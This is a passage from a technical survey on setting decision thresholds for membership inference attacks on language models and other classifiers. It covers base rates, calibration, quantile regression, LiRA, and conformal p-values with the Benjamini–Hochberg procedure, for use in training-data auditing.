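An attacker who knows the base rate can choose the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the posterior probability of membership. An answer of "member" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive). The expected cost of answering "non-member" is p × (cost of a false negative). "Member" is the cheaper answer when the posterior odds p/(1 − p) are greater than the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. By Bayes' rule, this means

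likelihood ratio > (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative) × (1 − π)/π

In the example with two normal distributions, the likelihood ratio at a score s is exp(0.7s − 0.245). If K is the right-hand side of the inequality, the best threshold on the score is (log K + 0.245)/0.7.

| Base rate | Both errors cost the same | A false positive costs 10 times as much | A false negative costs 10 times as much |
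|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 3.6 | −2.9 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 6.9 | 10.2 | 3.6 |

An author preparing a lawsuit might use the third column, because a false accusation can do serious harm. Someone removing leaked questions from a benchmark might use the last column, since dropping a clean question does little harm.

At a base rate of 1%, with false positives and false negatives weighted equally, an attack using the threshold of 6.9 would detect fewer than one in every billion members. The best policy is in effect to call every text a non-member, which is correct 99% of the time and requires no attack. Improving on that would take a better score, because moving the threshold on the same score would not help.

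### Checking and correcting an attack's probabilities

If an attack is meant to output probabilities, a tester can check them against texts of known status. The tester sorts the texts into bands by output, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and counts the members in each band. If the outputs are reliable, about 85% of the texts in the 0.8 to 0.9 band should be members.

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, compared their "privacy risk score" with the actual share of members. The score is a posterior probability of membership, computed with Bayes' rule and a base rate of 50%. They use a shadow model to estimate the score distributions of members and non-members separately for each class. On three classifiers trained on purchase records, the privacy risk score typically differed from the actual share of members by 0.05 to 0.09, while the outputs of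 an attack classifier typically differed from it by 0.25 to 0.26.

Song and Mittal attribute the larger error to the attack classifier's training, which pushes its outputs towards 0 or 1. This is probably only part of the reason. With unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest for a classifier that outputs the correct probabilities, but classifiers trained on limited data often become overconfident.

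The privacy risk score was also less reliable at the top of its range. On a classifier of Texas hospital records, only 83.4% of the records with a score of at least 0.9 were members, and only 85.4% of those with a score of 1. Song and Mittal had about 100 records per class, so a score of 1 may simply mean that no non-member in the shadow data had a similar output. The reliability check also does not measure how well an attack separates members from non-members, so in a balanced test, an attack that outputs 0.5 for every text is perfectly reliable even though it cannot tell them apart.

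Even outputs that pass the check are correct only for the base rate of the data behind them. Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, derive an attack's probability from the explicit assumption that half of the records are members. An attacker can correct such an output for the real base rate:

corrected odds = output / (1 − output) × π/(1 − π)

An output of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If half of the attack classifier's training data were members, the attacker can correct the output for the base rate by multiplying these odds by the odds of membership in the real pool. The corrected probability is 50% at a base rate of 10%, 8.3% at 1%, and 0.9% at 0.1%. If the training data had a different share of members, the attacker must also divide by the odds of membership in that data. The correction assumes that the classifier's outputs were reliable, and that members and non-members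 in the real pool score like those in the training data.

### Estimating the base rate

The base rate depends on the list of texts under test, so a web-scale corpus has no single base rate. For a list of old Wikipedia pages and a model that trained on Wikipedia, it may be close to 100%. For unpublished manuscripts it is close to zero, and for texts written after training ended it is exactly zero. An investigator can narrow it down with other evidence, such as server logs showing that a developer's crawler downloaded a publisher's pages.

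Another approach is to estimate the base rate from the scores. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give each tested text a p-value based on how its score ranks among those of known non-members. The p-values of non-members in the tested set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of members cluster near 0. Almost all p-values close to 1 therefore come from non-members, so counting them gives an estimate of how many tested texts are non-members.

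Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts are members, with scores from the two normal distributions. If all the texts were non-members, about 200 would have p-values above 0.8. With this mixture, about 172 do, which suggests that 86% are non-members and 14% are members. The estimate is below the true 20% because some members also have high p-values. Liu and colleagues reduce this error by estimating the density of p-values at 1, where members should be rarest.

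Low base rates are much harder to estimate. With 1,000 texts, chance moves the simple estimate by about six percentage points, which is too much to tell a base rate of 1% from zero. A larger sample reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct for known non-members that are poorly matched to the tested ones. If the tested non-members scored 0.05 standard deviations higher than the known ones, a list with no members would appear to contain 7% members.

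Known non-members of the right kind are often unavailable, so *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate artificial ones. Łapacz and colleagues tested the method on image generators, not language models. A second image generator redraws each picture, and the attacker compares the target model's behaviour on the originals and the copies. Generated pictures differ from real ones for reasons unrelated to membership, so the method also passes the originals through part of the second generator to give them similar artefacts. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average error was about six percentage points, which is accurate enough to tell whether a model used a tenth or half of a collection, but not to detect a base rate of 1%. They did not test collections with no members.

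### Reporting results when the base rate is unknown

An investigator who has no base rate can still report the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own base rates. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR together with the PPV at a stated base rate. They repeated a training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, and used coin flips to decide which of two matched documents to insert into the training data. Their reference was the official model, which had trained on the same data except for the replaced passages. No outside attacker would have such a good reference.

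At an FPR of 1%, a comparison with the reference identified 3.8% of the members that the model had seen once, and a version that standardised each token's score identified 8.8%. The PPVs below follow from these rates by Bayes' rule.

| Score | PPV at a base rate of 50% | PPV at 10% | PPV at 1% | Base rate needed for a PPV of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the reference | 79% | 30% | 3.7% | 70% |
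| Standardised comparison | 90% | 49% | 8.2% | 51% |

The last column is useful when people disagree about the base rate. Someone who believes that fewer than half of the listed documents were in the training data can see that neither score is enough to conclude with 90% confidence that a particular document was included.

The base rate matters less when the investigator has more evidence about the same work. In the earlier example of a book with 16 chapters and independent scores, the chapters' likelihood ratios multiply. An average score of 0.7, which is typical of members, therefore gives a combined ratio of about 50. The probability that the book was in the training data is then 98% at a base rate of 50%, 85% at 10% and 34% at 1%. A single chapter with a score of 0.7 has a ratio of only 1.3, so the probability stays close to the base rate.

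## Ways of choosing the threshold

The cost-based threshold requires a base rate and the score distributions of members and non-members, and an attacker of a real model seldom has any of these. The attacker may have some texts known to be members or non-members, and procedures for choosing a threshold differ mainly in which kind of known texts they require. Some procedures set one threshold for all texts, and others set a separate threshold for each text.

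### Labelled members and non-members

An attacker with known texts of both kinds can compute the TPR and the FPR at every possible threshold and keep the best one. One common criterion is *Youden's index*, the TPR minus the FPR, which is the same quantity as the membership advantage. Another is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of members and the share of non-members that the attack labels correctly:

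balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 = 1/2 + (TPR − FPR) / 2

Maximizing balanced accuracy always gives the same threshold as maximizing Youden's index, because the two measures differ only in scale. In the example with two normal distributions, that threshold is 0.35, where the FPR is 36%. Neither criterion limits the FPR or depends on the base rate.

Labelled members are easy to get only when a developer has published the training data. Pythia's developers did so and also saved copies of each model during training. Wang and colleagues took the copy from step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass over the data. They used texts the model had processed before that step as members and later texts as non-members. Both groups come from the same corpus, and classifiers trained on the texts alone could not tell the two groups apart. Outsiders cannot label texts this way for a commercial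 model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* that several attacks on single texts, including Min-K% Prob, assume that known members are available for setting the threshold.

### Tuning on the texts under test

A tester who picks the threshold and measures accuracy on the same labelled texts will overestimate the accuracy. If the score is pure noise and the tester has 50 members and 50 non-members, the best threshold will have a balanced accuracy of about 56% on average, instead of the true 50%. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the figure is about 51.4%. The error is small on large test sets, but it can be as large as the effects researchers report for pre-trained language models.

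In their attack on retrieval databases, Nguyen and colleagues describe choosing the threshold on a held-out calibration set, for instance by balanced accuracy, and then applying it to the evaluation set. For their results, however, they define accuracy as the value at the best threshold on the ROC curve. This probably changed their accuracies little, since they used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members and most of the accuracies were far above 50%.

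Testers can remove this bias by choosing the threshold on one half of the labelled texts and measuring accuracy on the other half. The result would still be optimistic as an estimate of an outsider's accuracy, because the tester chose the threshold using known members of the target model's training data. A TPR at a fixed FPR is also optimistic when the tester reads it off the target's own ROC curve, because an attacker would still have to find the threshold that achieves it.

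### Known non-members and a chosen FPR

Known non-members are much easier to collect than known members. A text that first appeared after the model's training ended must be a non-member, and so must an unpublished manuscript that never left its author's computer. With non-members alone, an attacker cannot estimate the TPR but can still control the FPR, in four steps:

1. The attacker chooses the highest acceptable FPR, α.
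2. The attacker computes the scores of the known non-members, which form the calibration set.
3. The attacker sets the threshold at the score that a share α of them exceed.
4. The attacker labels a new text a member if its score is higher than the threshold.

With 1,000 non-members and an α of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, because ten scores lie above it.

In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) set the threshold at a false positive rate of 10% to attack ClinicalBERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words in hospital notes. Their score compares the target with a reference model trained on medical abstracts. At that threshold, the attack found 79.2% of members, against 15.6% for the plain loss.

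An older rule puts the threshold at the average loss of the training texts. Only someone with inside knowledge has that average, and the rule gives no control over the FPR. In a test using the plain loss, the share of "member" answers that were correct was almost the same with either threshold, at 61.5% for the average loss and 61.2% for the 10% rule.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) also describes attacks that set a single threshold at, for example, the top 10% of scores from random or synthetic non-members. A 10% limit is far too lenient for an accusation against a developer.

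A few undetected members in the calibration set make the attack slightly too cautious but do little harm. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, point out that an attacker can use a random sample from the same source if only a small fraction of that source was in the training data. In the example with two normal distributions, if 5% of the calibration texts are members, the threshold for an FPR of 1% rises from 2.33 to 2.40, which lowers the true FPR to 0.8% and the TPR from 5.2% to 4.5%.

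The problem is more serious when the calibration texts differ in kind from the texts under test. Mireshghallah and colleagues used two sets of non-members: held-out notes from the training collection and notes from another collection, i2b2. With the plain loss as the score, the AUC was 0.662 with the held-out notes and 0.812 with i2b2, so the i2b2 notes must generally have had higher losses than the held-out notes. A threshold set for a 10% FPR on the i2b2 notes would probably have labelled more than 10% of the held-out notes as members.

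### How many non-members a claim requires

Even with calibration texts of exactly the right kind, chance affects the threshold. Suppose the attacker has n non-members and uses their highest score as the threshold, so that none of them is a false positive. The true FPR is still above zero, because some other non-members would score higher. It exceeds a value p only if none of the n texts belongs to the top share p of all non-members, which has the probability

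probability that the true FPR is above p = (1 − p)^n

If the true false positive rate (FPR) is 0.3%, the chance of seeing no false positives among 1,000 non-members is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. An attacker who sees none can therefore be 95% confident only that the FPR is below about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after zero false positives among n non-members is 3/n. Showing that the FPR is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 non-members, or more if any of them score above the threshold.

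The table gives the 95% limits for calibration sets of different sizes. The last column is for a threshold that 1% of the calibration texts exceed.

| Known non-members | True FPR may be as high as, with the threshold at the highest score | True FPR may be as high as, with the threshold at an observed FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | Not possible, since 1% is less than one text |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
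| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.2% |

*Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) is an example of the first row. It sets its threshold from 60 non-members, after tests with reference sets of several sizes. Sixty texts may be enough to set a threshold near the middle of the non-member scores, but they are too few to support any claim of an FPR near 1%.

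An attacker with a small calibration set also finds fewer members, because the threshold has to be stricter to allow for chance. In the example with two normal distributions, the ideal threshold for an FPR of 0.1% finds 0.84% of members. An attacker with 3,000 non-members who wants 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 0.1% must set the threshold at the highest non-member score, typically about 3.5, and finds only about 0.26% of members. With 10,000 non-members, the attacker can let four of them score above the threshold and finds about 0.45%.

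These calculations assume that the calibration texts are independent and come from the same source as the non-members under test. A thousand pages from one website, all with the same layout and author, carry less information than a thousand unrelated pages. If the calibration texts come from a different source than the non-members, a larger sample does not correct for the difference.

### Borrowing a threshold from a reference model

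An attacker who can train a model similar to the target has labelled texts of both kinds without knowing anything about the target's members. Jayaraman and colleagues turned this into a general procedure, which they applied to classifiers:

1. The attacker draws a training set of the same size and from the same distribution as the target's, and trains a model in the same way.
2. The attacker scores a sample of members and non-members of this reference model, mixed according to the expected base rate.
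3. Among the thresholds whose FPR is at most α, the attacker picks the one with the highest TPR.
4. The attacker applies this threshold to scores from the target model.

The mixture in step 2 does not affect the threshold in step 3. It matters only to an attacker who wants the highest PPV instead.

On a model of customer purchases, the choice of threshold made a large difference to the simple loss attack. Yeom and colleagues' original rule, which sets the threshold at the expected training loss, gave an advantage of 0.34. Jayaraman and colleagues increased this to 0.62 by choosing the threshold with the highest advantage. No loss threshold could meet an FPR limit below 10%. Shokri and colleagues' attack classifier could meet a 1% limit when the threshold on its output was raised from the default 0.5 to 0.80, but its advantage fell from 0.51 to 0.018.

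The first step takes far too much compute for a large language model. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes getting labels from small fine-tuned models, which takes less. Anyone who fine-tunes a model knows which texts it trained on, so an attacker can collect as many labelled examples as they like. The paper uses these examples to train an attack classifier, but they could also be used to set a threshold.

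These labels describe models fine-tuned on small datasets, where the traces of training are strong. In Wang and colleagues' tests on pre-trained Pythia models, only one attack, MoPe, stood out at an FPR of 1%. On the smallest model, its TPR was 2.5 times what guessing would give, and the gain shrank on larger models. A threshold that suits a fine-tuned model could be a poor choice for a pre-trained one, and whether it transfers in practice needs to be measured separately.

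### The 45th-percentile rule

Ren and colleagues set a threshold for an attacker who has no known members and no non-members of the same kind as the texts under test. They assumed the attacker has only an *auxiliary* set of non-members from any source, such as news articles from 2024. Their rule labels a text a member if its loss is below the 45th percentile of the losses in the auxiliary set, since a lower loss suggests membership.

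This rule labels about 45% of non-members as members by design, an error rate too high for classifying single texts. Ren and colleagues intended it for a majority vote on whole datasets. They label a dataset of 500 texts a member if more than half of its texts have losses below the threshold. The vote is correct if the threshold lies between the median loss of members and the median loss of non-members. They reasoned that the median of the auxiliary set should be close to that of other non-members, and that the 45th percentile lies slightly below it, towards the members' median.

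In the example with two normal distributions, the rule labels 45% of non-members and 72% of members as members. If the texts are independent, a majority vote over 500 texts wrongly labels about 1% of non-member datasets as members, and it almost always labels member datasets correctly. But if the tested non-members score 0.2 standard deviations higher than the auxiliary ones, about 53% of them are above the threshold, and the vote wrongly labels about 90% of non-member datasets as members.

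Ren and colleagues' own results show how much the auxiliary set matters. They used the rule as a baseline, with the Pile as the members and two sets of non-members, 2024 web pages (FineWeb) and New Yorker caption contest entries.

| Target model | Non-members under test | Auxiliary set | Result of the vote, using the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Web pages | Captions | Labelled every dataset a member |
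| Pythia-6.9B | Captions | Web pages | Labelled every dataset correctly |
| Pythia-12B | Web pages | Captions | Labelled every dataset a member |

The vote gave the same results when Min-K% Prob or the zlib ratio replaced the loss. For single texts, Ren and colleagues report a TPR of 87.7% and a PPV of 56.1% for the loss on Pythia-1.4B. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the FPR would be about 69%. The same calculation gives about 7% for Pythia-6.9B. The rule was meant to produce 45% for both models.

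The rule can also fail by labelling every dataset a non-member. The vote using the loss did this on GPT-4o with three of the four sets that Ren and colleagues treated as members.

SMI avoids a threshold on the loss. It paraphrases the second half of each text and tests whether the average loss on that half rises. The loss should rise more for members, since the model trained on the original wording. SMI labels the dataset a member if the rise is statistically much clearer than in the auxiliary set, by two fixed margins. The average F1 score, which combines the TPR and the PPV, was 0.984 on open language models and 0.969 on GPT-4o. However, the results for each group of 100 test datasets are close to one result repeated, because the datasets are random samples of 500 texts from one collection, which may hold as few as 900.

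Ren and colleagues also show why collecting more texts does not fix a mismatched auxiliary set. If two groups of n texts differ at all in their average score, the p-value of a test comparing them shrinks exponentially as n grows. For example, with a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the one-sided p-value is about 0.06 for 500 texts in each group and less than one in a million for 5,000. With enough texts, a dataset of non-members will therefore look like a training set merely because it comes from a different source than the auxiliary set.

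### A threshold for each text

Texts differ in difficulty, so a single threshold on the loss is too strict for some and too lenient for others. The difficulty-corrected scores described earlier are one solution, and they amount to moving the threshold from text to text. For the reference difference with a threshold t,

L_ref(x) − L(x) ≥ t is the same condition as L(x) ≤ L_ref(x) − t

With t = 0.5, the ferry sentence, which has a loss of 2.30 under the reference model, counts as a member if the target's loss on it is at most 1.80. The legal disclaimer has a reference loss of 0.90, so the target's loss on it must be at most 0.40. After training, the ferry sentence has a loss of 1.61 under the target and counts as a member. The disclaimer does not, although its loss of 0.90 is lower.

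Zhang, Bertran and Roth (2024), in *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference*, write all these attacks in one form. The answer is "member" if s(x) ≥ q(x), where s is the score and q a threshold that may depend on the text. The offline version of LiRA, for instance, estimates how the score of x varies among models not trained on x, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and uses

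q(x) = μ(x) + z × σ(x)

where z is 2.33 for an FPR of 1% and 1.64 for 5%. In terms of the loss, the ferry sentence has a mean of 2.30 and a standard deviation of 0.40, so its loss must be below 1.37 for a "member" answer at an FPR of 1% and below 1.64 at 5%. The trained model's loss of 1.61 meets only the second condition.

In *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2022), Ye and colleagues classify attacks by what the threshold depends on. In Attack P, the attacker computes the threshold from the target model's scores on a population of other texts, so it varies between models but is the same for all texts. In Attack R, the attacker uses reference models to compute a separate threshold for each text, which stays the same for every target model. In Attack D, the threshold depends on both the model and the text. The attacker trains new models to imitate the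 target's outputs and computes the threshold from the text's scores on them. Mireshghallah and colleagues set the threshold as in Attack P, but their score already includes a correction from a reference model.

### Predicting the threshold from the text

Reference models are the expensive part of a per-text threshold. Bertran and colleagues replace them with one model that predicts the threshold from the example itself, by a method called *quantile regression*. An ordinary regression model predicts the average outcome for a given input. A quantile regression model predicts the value that the outcome exceeds only a given share of the time, for instance 1%. The attack has four steps:

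1. The attacker collects many examples that were not in the target's training data.
2. The attacker computes the target's score for each of them.
3. The attacker trains a separate, usually much smaller, model to predict from each example the score that only a share α of similar non-members would exceed.
4. The attacker labels a new example a member if its actual score is at least as high as the predicted one.

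The training in step 3 uses the *pinball loss*. If the predicted threshold is q and the actual score is s, the loss is

α × (q − s) if the threshold is above the score, and (1 − α) × (s − q) if it is below

With α = 1%, the loss is 0.01 for a threshold one unit above a score and 0.99 for a threshold one unit below it. Raising the threshold slightly therefore reduces the total loss as long as more than 1% of the scores lie above it. The total loss is lowest at the desired threshold, where exactly 1% of the scores lie above it.

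Bertran and colleagues prove that the FPR of this attack equals α if the model minimises the pinball loss over the whole distribution of non-members and can shift all its predictions by any constant. If it can also shift its predictions separately for some group of examples, the FPR is correct within that group. For example, code and poetry could both have an FPR of 1%, where a single threshold might give 2% for code and almost 0% for poetry. In practice the attacker has a finite sample and minimises the loss imperfectly, so they should check the model's FPR on non-members it wasn't fitted on.

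On image classifiers, the method's success depended on the amount of data. The table gives the PPV at an FPR of 0.1% with equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Training data of the classifier | One threshold for all images | LiRA with eight reference models | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.9% | 93.7% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.8% | 99.0% | 85.4% |
| ImageNet | 46.8% | 98.7% | 99.6% |

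The last two figures for ImageNet correspond to TPRs of about 8% for LiRA and 28% for quantile regression, although they look similar. For the two CIFAR collections, Bertran and colleagues had only 25,000 images for learning the thresholds, which they suggest explains the weaker results. They also found that the method with the lowest pinball loss on non-members was always the best attack. An attacker can compute that loss without any known members, and so can choose between methods before attacking.

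### Quantile regression on language models

Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to fine-tuned language models. Five copies of a model with 125 or 160 million parameters each predict a mean and standard deviation for a text's score. The attacker combines the predictions and computes the threshold with the offline LiRA formula. The target models had up to 7 billion parameters and trained for one epoch on half of a dataset, while the regression models trained on 50,000 to 100,000 texts from the other half.

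The table gives TPRs for Pythia-6.9B, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text (WikiText) or news articles (XSum). LiRA used four reference models with 2.8 billion parameters each. The variant in the third row uses the same standard deviation for all texts.

| Threshold | WikiText, 0.1% FPR | WikiText, 1% FPR | XSum, 0.1% FPR | XSum, 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the loss | 0.04% | 1.1% | 0.15% | 2.7% |
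| LiRA | 10.5% | 50.7% | 7.8% | 50.9% |
| LiRA, common standard deviation | 5.9% | 40.7% | 22.5% | 77.0% |
| Quantile regression | 19.3% | 58.5% | 36.9% | 72.7% |

The loss attack with one threshold for all texts did no better than guessing on WikiText at an FPR of 1%. WikiText contains texts of very different lengths and topics, so their difficulty varies widely and a threshold for each text matters more. Quantile regression took about 6% of the computing time of LiRA and needs no knowledge of the target's design. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, it found 61.9% of the members of WikiText at an FPR of 1%, while LiRA with reference models from a different family found at most 17.3%.

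The comparison is somewhat unfair to LiRA because it used only four reference models, while Carlini and colleagues used 64 to 256 and Hayes and colleagues used 128. Four models give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation, which is probably why using one value for all texts often worked better. The data are also ideal for quantile regression, since the attacker holds a random half of the dataset the developer used. An outsider would have to find tens of thousands of similar non-members elsewhere.

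Even with five regression models, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fluctuated across repeated runs, though at 1% it was stable. The test sets held 11,000 to 26,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 11 to 26 false positives.

Correcting the score for a text's difficulty adds little once the threshold depends on the text. Zhang and colleagues found that Min-K% Prob and the zlib ratio usually beat the plain loss when all texts share a threshold. This advantage often disappeared after calibration with LiRA or quantile regression, and with LiRA the zlib ratio and the loss performed almost identically.

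### Neighbours instead of reference models

*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) requires no model training, unlike quantile regression. Offline LiRA computes the mean and standard deviation of an example's scores across many models that did not train on it. Rita and colleagues instead compute them from the target model's scores on many similar examples, or neighbours. Mattern and colleagues' neighbourhood attack on language models is similar, but Rita and colleagues also estimate the spread of the neighbours' scores, which lets them compute how unusual the original example's score is.

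The neighbours have to be at the right distance from the original. If they are too different, their scores are a poor guide to its difficulty. If they are too similar and the original is a member, the model will score them like members too, so comparing scores no longer reveals membership. Rita and colleagues know of no way to compute the right distance for a given example. They either pick the most similar images of the same class from a test set or have an image generator redraw the original with a medium to large amount of change. An auditor inside the company can also score the neighbours on an early copy of the model, saved before it had memorised much.

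| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 | One threshold for all images | Neighbours, with an early copy | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| Training with differential privacy | 0.65% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

These figures are high partly because Rita and colleagues gave the tested images wrong labels, which a classifier can learn only by memorising them. They also report the best result over many settings of the image generator and choose the early copy that reveals the most. Both choices rely on known members of the target's training set, so the figures are optimistic in the same way as results from a threshold tuned on the test set.

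It is also unclear whether the thresholds have the intended FPR. The scores of twenty different images on one model may vary less than the scores of one image on twenty models, so an attacker would have to check the FPR on known non-members. Rita and colleagues left language models to future work.

### One threshold, many false positive rates

If an attacker sets a single threshold at an FPR of 1%, that 1% is an average over texts, and the FPRs of individual texts may differ widely. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that the FPR of pooled scores equals this average. The FPR of one text is how often the attack would label it a member across many models that did not train on it.

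Suppose non-member scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for half of the texts and 1 for the other half. A threshold of about 3.08 gives an overall FPR of 1%, but the FPR is 0.1% for the first group and 1.9% for the second. An author whose text is in the second group is therefore much more likely to receive a false "member" answer, and the overall FPR does not show this difference.

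Scores from LiRA's online version also have this problem, even though they account for each text's difficulty. Researchers usually compute the scores for many texts on many models, pool them and draw one ROC curve. Jälkö and colleagues compared the TPR from such a pooled curve with the average of the per-example TPRs, which they measured with 4,096 models at an FPR of 1% for each example. The pooled curve overstated the average TPR in all their settings, which covered image classifiers and a model for tabular data.

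Their remedy is to standardise the scores before pooling them:

standardised score = (score − μ(x)) / σ(x)

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are again the mean and standard deviation for models not trained on x, and the sign is reversed for any text that scores lower when it is a member. If the scores follow normal distributions, every text's non-member scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so one threshold gives every text the same FPR. Offline LiRA already standardises scores this way. With standardised scores, the estimated TPR stayed close to the true average even with 64 models. When members and non-members have different standard deviations, a threshold on this score no longer gives the highest possible TPR, but the FPR remains correct.

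A few people may be very exposed even when the average is correct. Jälkö and colleagues cite Aerni and colleagues, who found that at an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR was 99.9% for some records but averaged 4% over all records.

### Sampling from a fixed pool

Jälkö and colleagues describe a second error, which affects the reference models themselves. In principle, each reference model should have a fresh training set from the underlying source. In practice, researchers have one pool of N₊ texts and train each model on N of them, often half. The training sets then overlap, and the models resemble one another more than they should. Classical sampling theory gives the size of the effect:

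observed variance ≈ true variance × (1 − N/N₊)

When each model trains on half of the pool, the observed variance is half the true variance. The scores of members and non-members then seem about 1.4 times as far apart as they are. An attack with a true AUC of 0.69 would appear to have an AUC of 0.76.

The same error would shift a per-text threshold. An attacker who aims for a 1% FPR but underestimates σ(x) by a factor of 1.4 sets the threshold only 1.64 true standard deviations above the mean, which gives an FPR of 5%. This is the worst case, in which all the variation between models comes from the choice of training texts.

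The simplest correction is to divide the observed variance by 1 − N/N₊. An evaluator must also spread out the test scores of members and non-members around each group's average by the corresponding factor. This second step requires knowing which texts are members, so it can be used in an evaluation but not in an attack.

The simple correction can overcorrect, because some of the variation between models comes from random choices during training that are unrelated to the pool. Jälkö and colleagues therefore suggest training models on at least two different fractions of the pool and fitting a line to the variances, which separates the two sources. In their experiments, the uncorrected AUC was too high, and the error grew with the fraction. On a tabular dataset, the simple correction made the AUC too low at large fractions, and the fitted version was more accurate. They did not test language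 models, but LiRA's measured success on them may be partly inflated in the same way, since the standard procedure trains each reference model on a random half of the collection.

### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Data the attacker needs | Error it controls | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index or balanced accuracy | Known members and non-members of the target | The average of the two error rates, with no limit on the FPR | Outsiders rarely have known members, and accuracy is too high if measured on the same texts |
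| Minimum expected cost | A base rate, the costs of both errors and both score distributions | The expected cost per text | The base rate is often a guess |
| Quantile of non-member scores | Non-members like the tested texts, about 3,000 or more for an FPR of 0.1% | The average FPR over all texts | The calibration texts come from a different source |
| Threshold from a reference model | Similar data and the training recipe | The FPR on the reference model | The target differs from the reference model |
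| 45th-percentile rule | Any non-members | A 45% FPR per text, for use in a majority vote | A small difference between the auxiliary and tested texts |
| Reference models for each text | Similar data and many trained models | The FPR for each text | The cost, and overlapping training sets |
| Quantile regression | Tens of thousands of similar non-members and a small model | The average FPR, and the FPR within groups that the model can distinguish | Too little data to learn the thresholds |
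| Neighbours of each text | Similar non-members or a way to generate them | The FPR for each text, approximately and without proof | Neighbours that are too close or too distant |

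## Thresholds with guaranteed error rates, and whether the guarantees hold

Most of the procedures above limit the FPR. Someone who accuses a developer of using many works needs instead to limit the share of those works that the developer did not use. Liu and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which Strike 3 Holdings, a film company, alleged that Meta had infringed at least 2,396 of its films, with possible damages of more than $350 million. The FPR alone does not determine the share of false accusations, which also depends on the base rate. A two-step method from statistics limits this share even when the base rate is unknown.

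### Conformal p-values

In the first step, the auditor ranks each text's score among the scores of known non-members, the calibration set. The *conformal p-value* is this rank expressed as a fraction. With n calibration texts, a text with score s has

p = (1 + number of calibration texts that score at least s) / (n + 1)

With 99 calibration texts, a text that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 0.01. If four of them score at least as high as the text, its p-value is 0.05.

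If the tested text is also a non-member and comes from the same source as the calibration texts, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is 5%. This argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the 100 scores would not change the probability of any arrangement. The argument uses only ranks, so it works for any score and doesn't require normal distributions or reference models. If the score is poor, the auditor will find few members, but the error rate for non-members is still correct.

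In the LiRA example, the p-value of 0.04 for the ferry sentence came from comparing one text across many models, whereas a conformal p-value comes from comparing many texts on one model. The dispute over whether such guarantees mean anything in court centres on this difference.

A small calibration set limits how finely an auditor can set the error rate. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, note that 99 calibration texts allow only steps of one percentage point, so a test set at 2.5% has an error rate of 2%.

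### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

In the second step, the auditor uses all the p-values together to decide where to put the cut-off. The usual method is the procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. It limits the *false identification rate* (FIR), which is the expected share of non-members among the named texts. An empty list counts as having no errors. For m tested texts and a target FIR of q, the auditor

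1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest,
2. compares the k-th smallest p-value with the limit (k/m) × q,
3. finds the largest k for which the p-value does not exceed its limit, and
4. names the k texts with the smallest p-values.

In this invented example, the auditor tests ten texts against 99 calibration texts, with a target of 10%.

| Rank k | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
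| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No |

The auditor names the first five texts as members. Even if all ten were non-members, on average only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 of them would have a p-value of 0.05 or less. Five texts do, so the estimated share of errors is at most 0.5/5, or 10%. The procedure chooses the most lenient cut-off that keeps this estimate within the target. A 5% target would halve all the limits, and the auditor would name only two texts.

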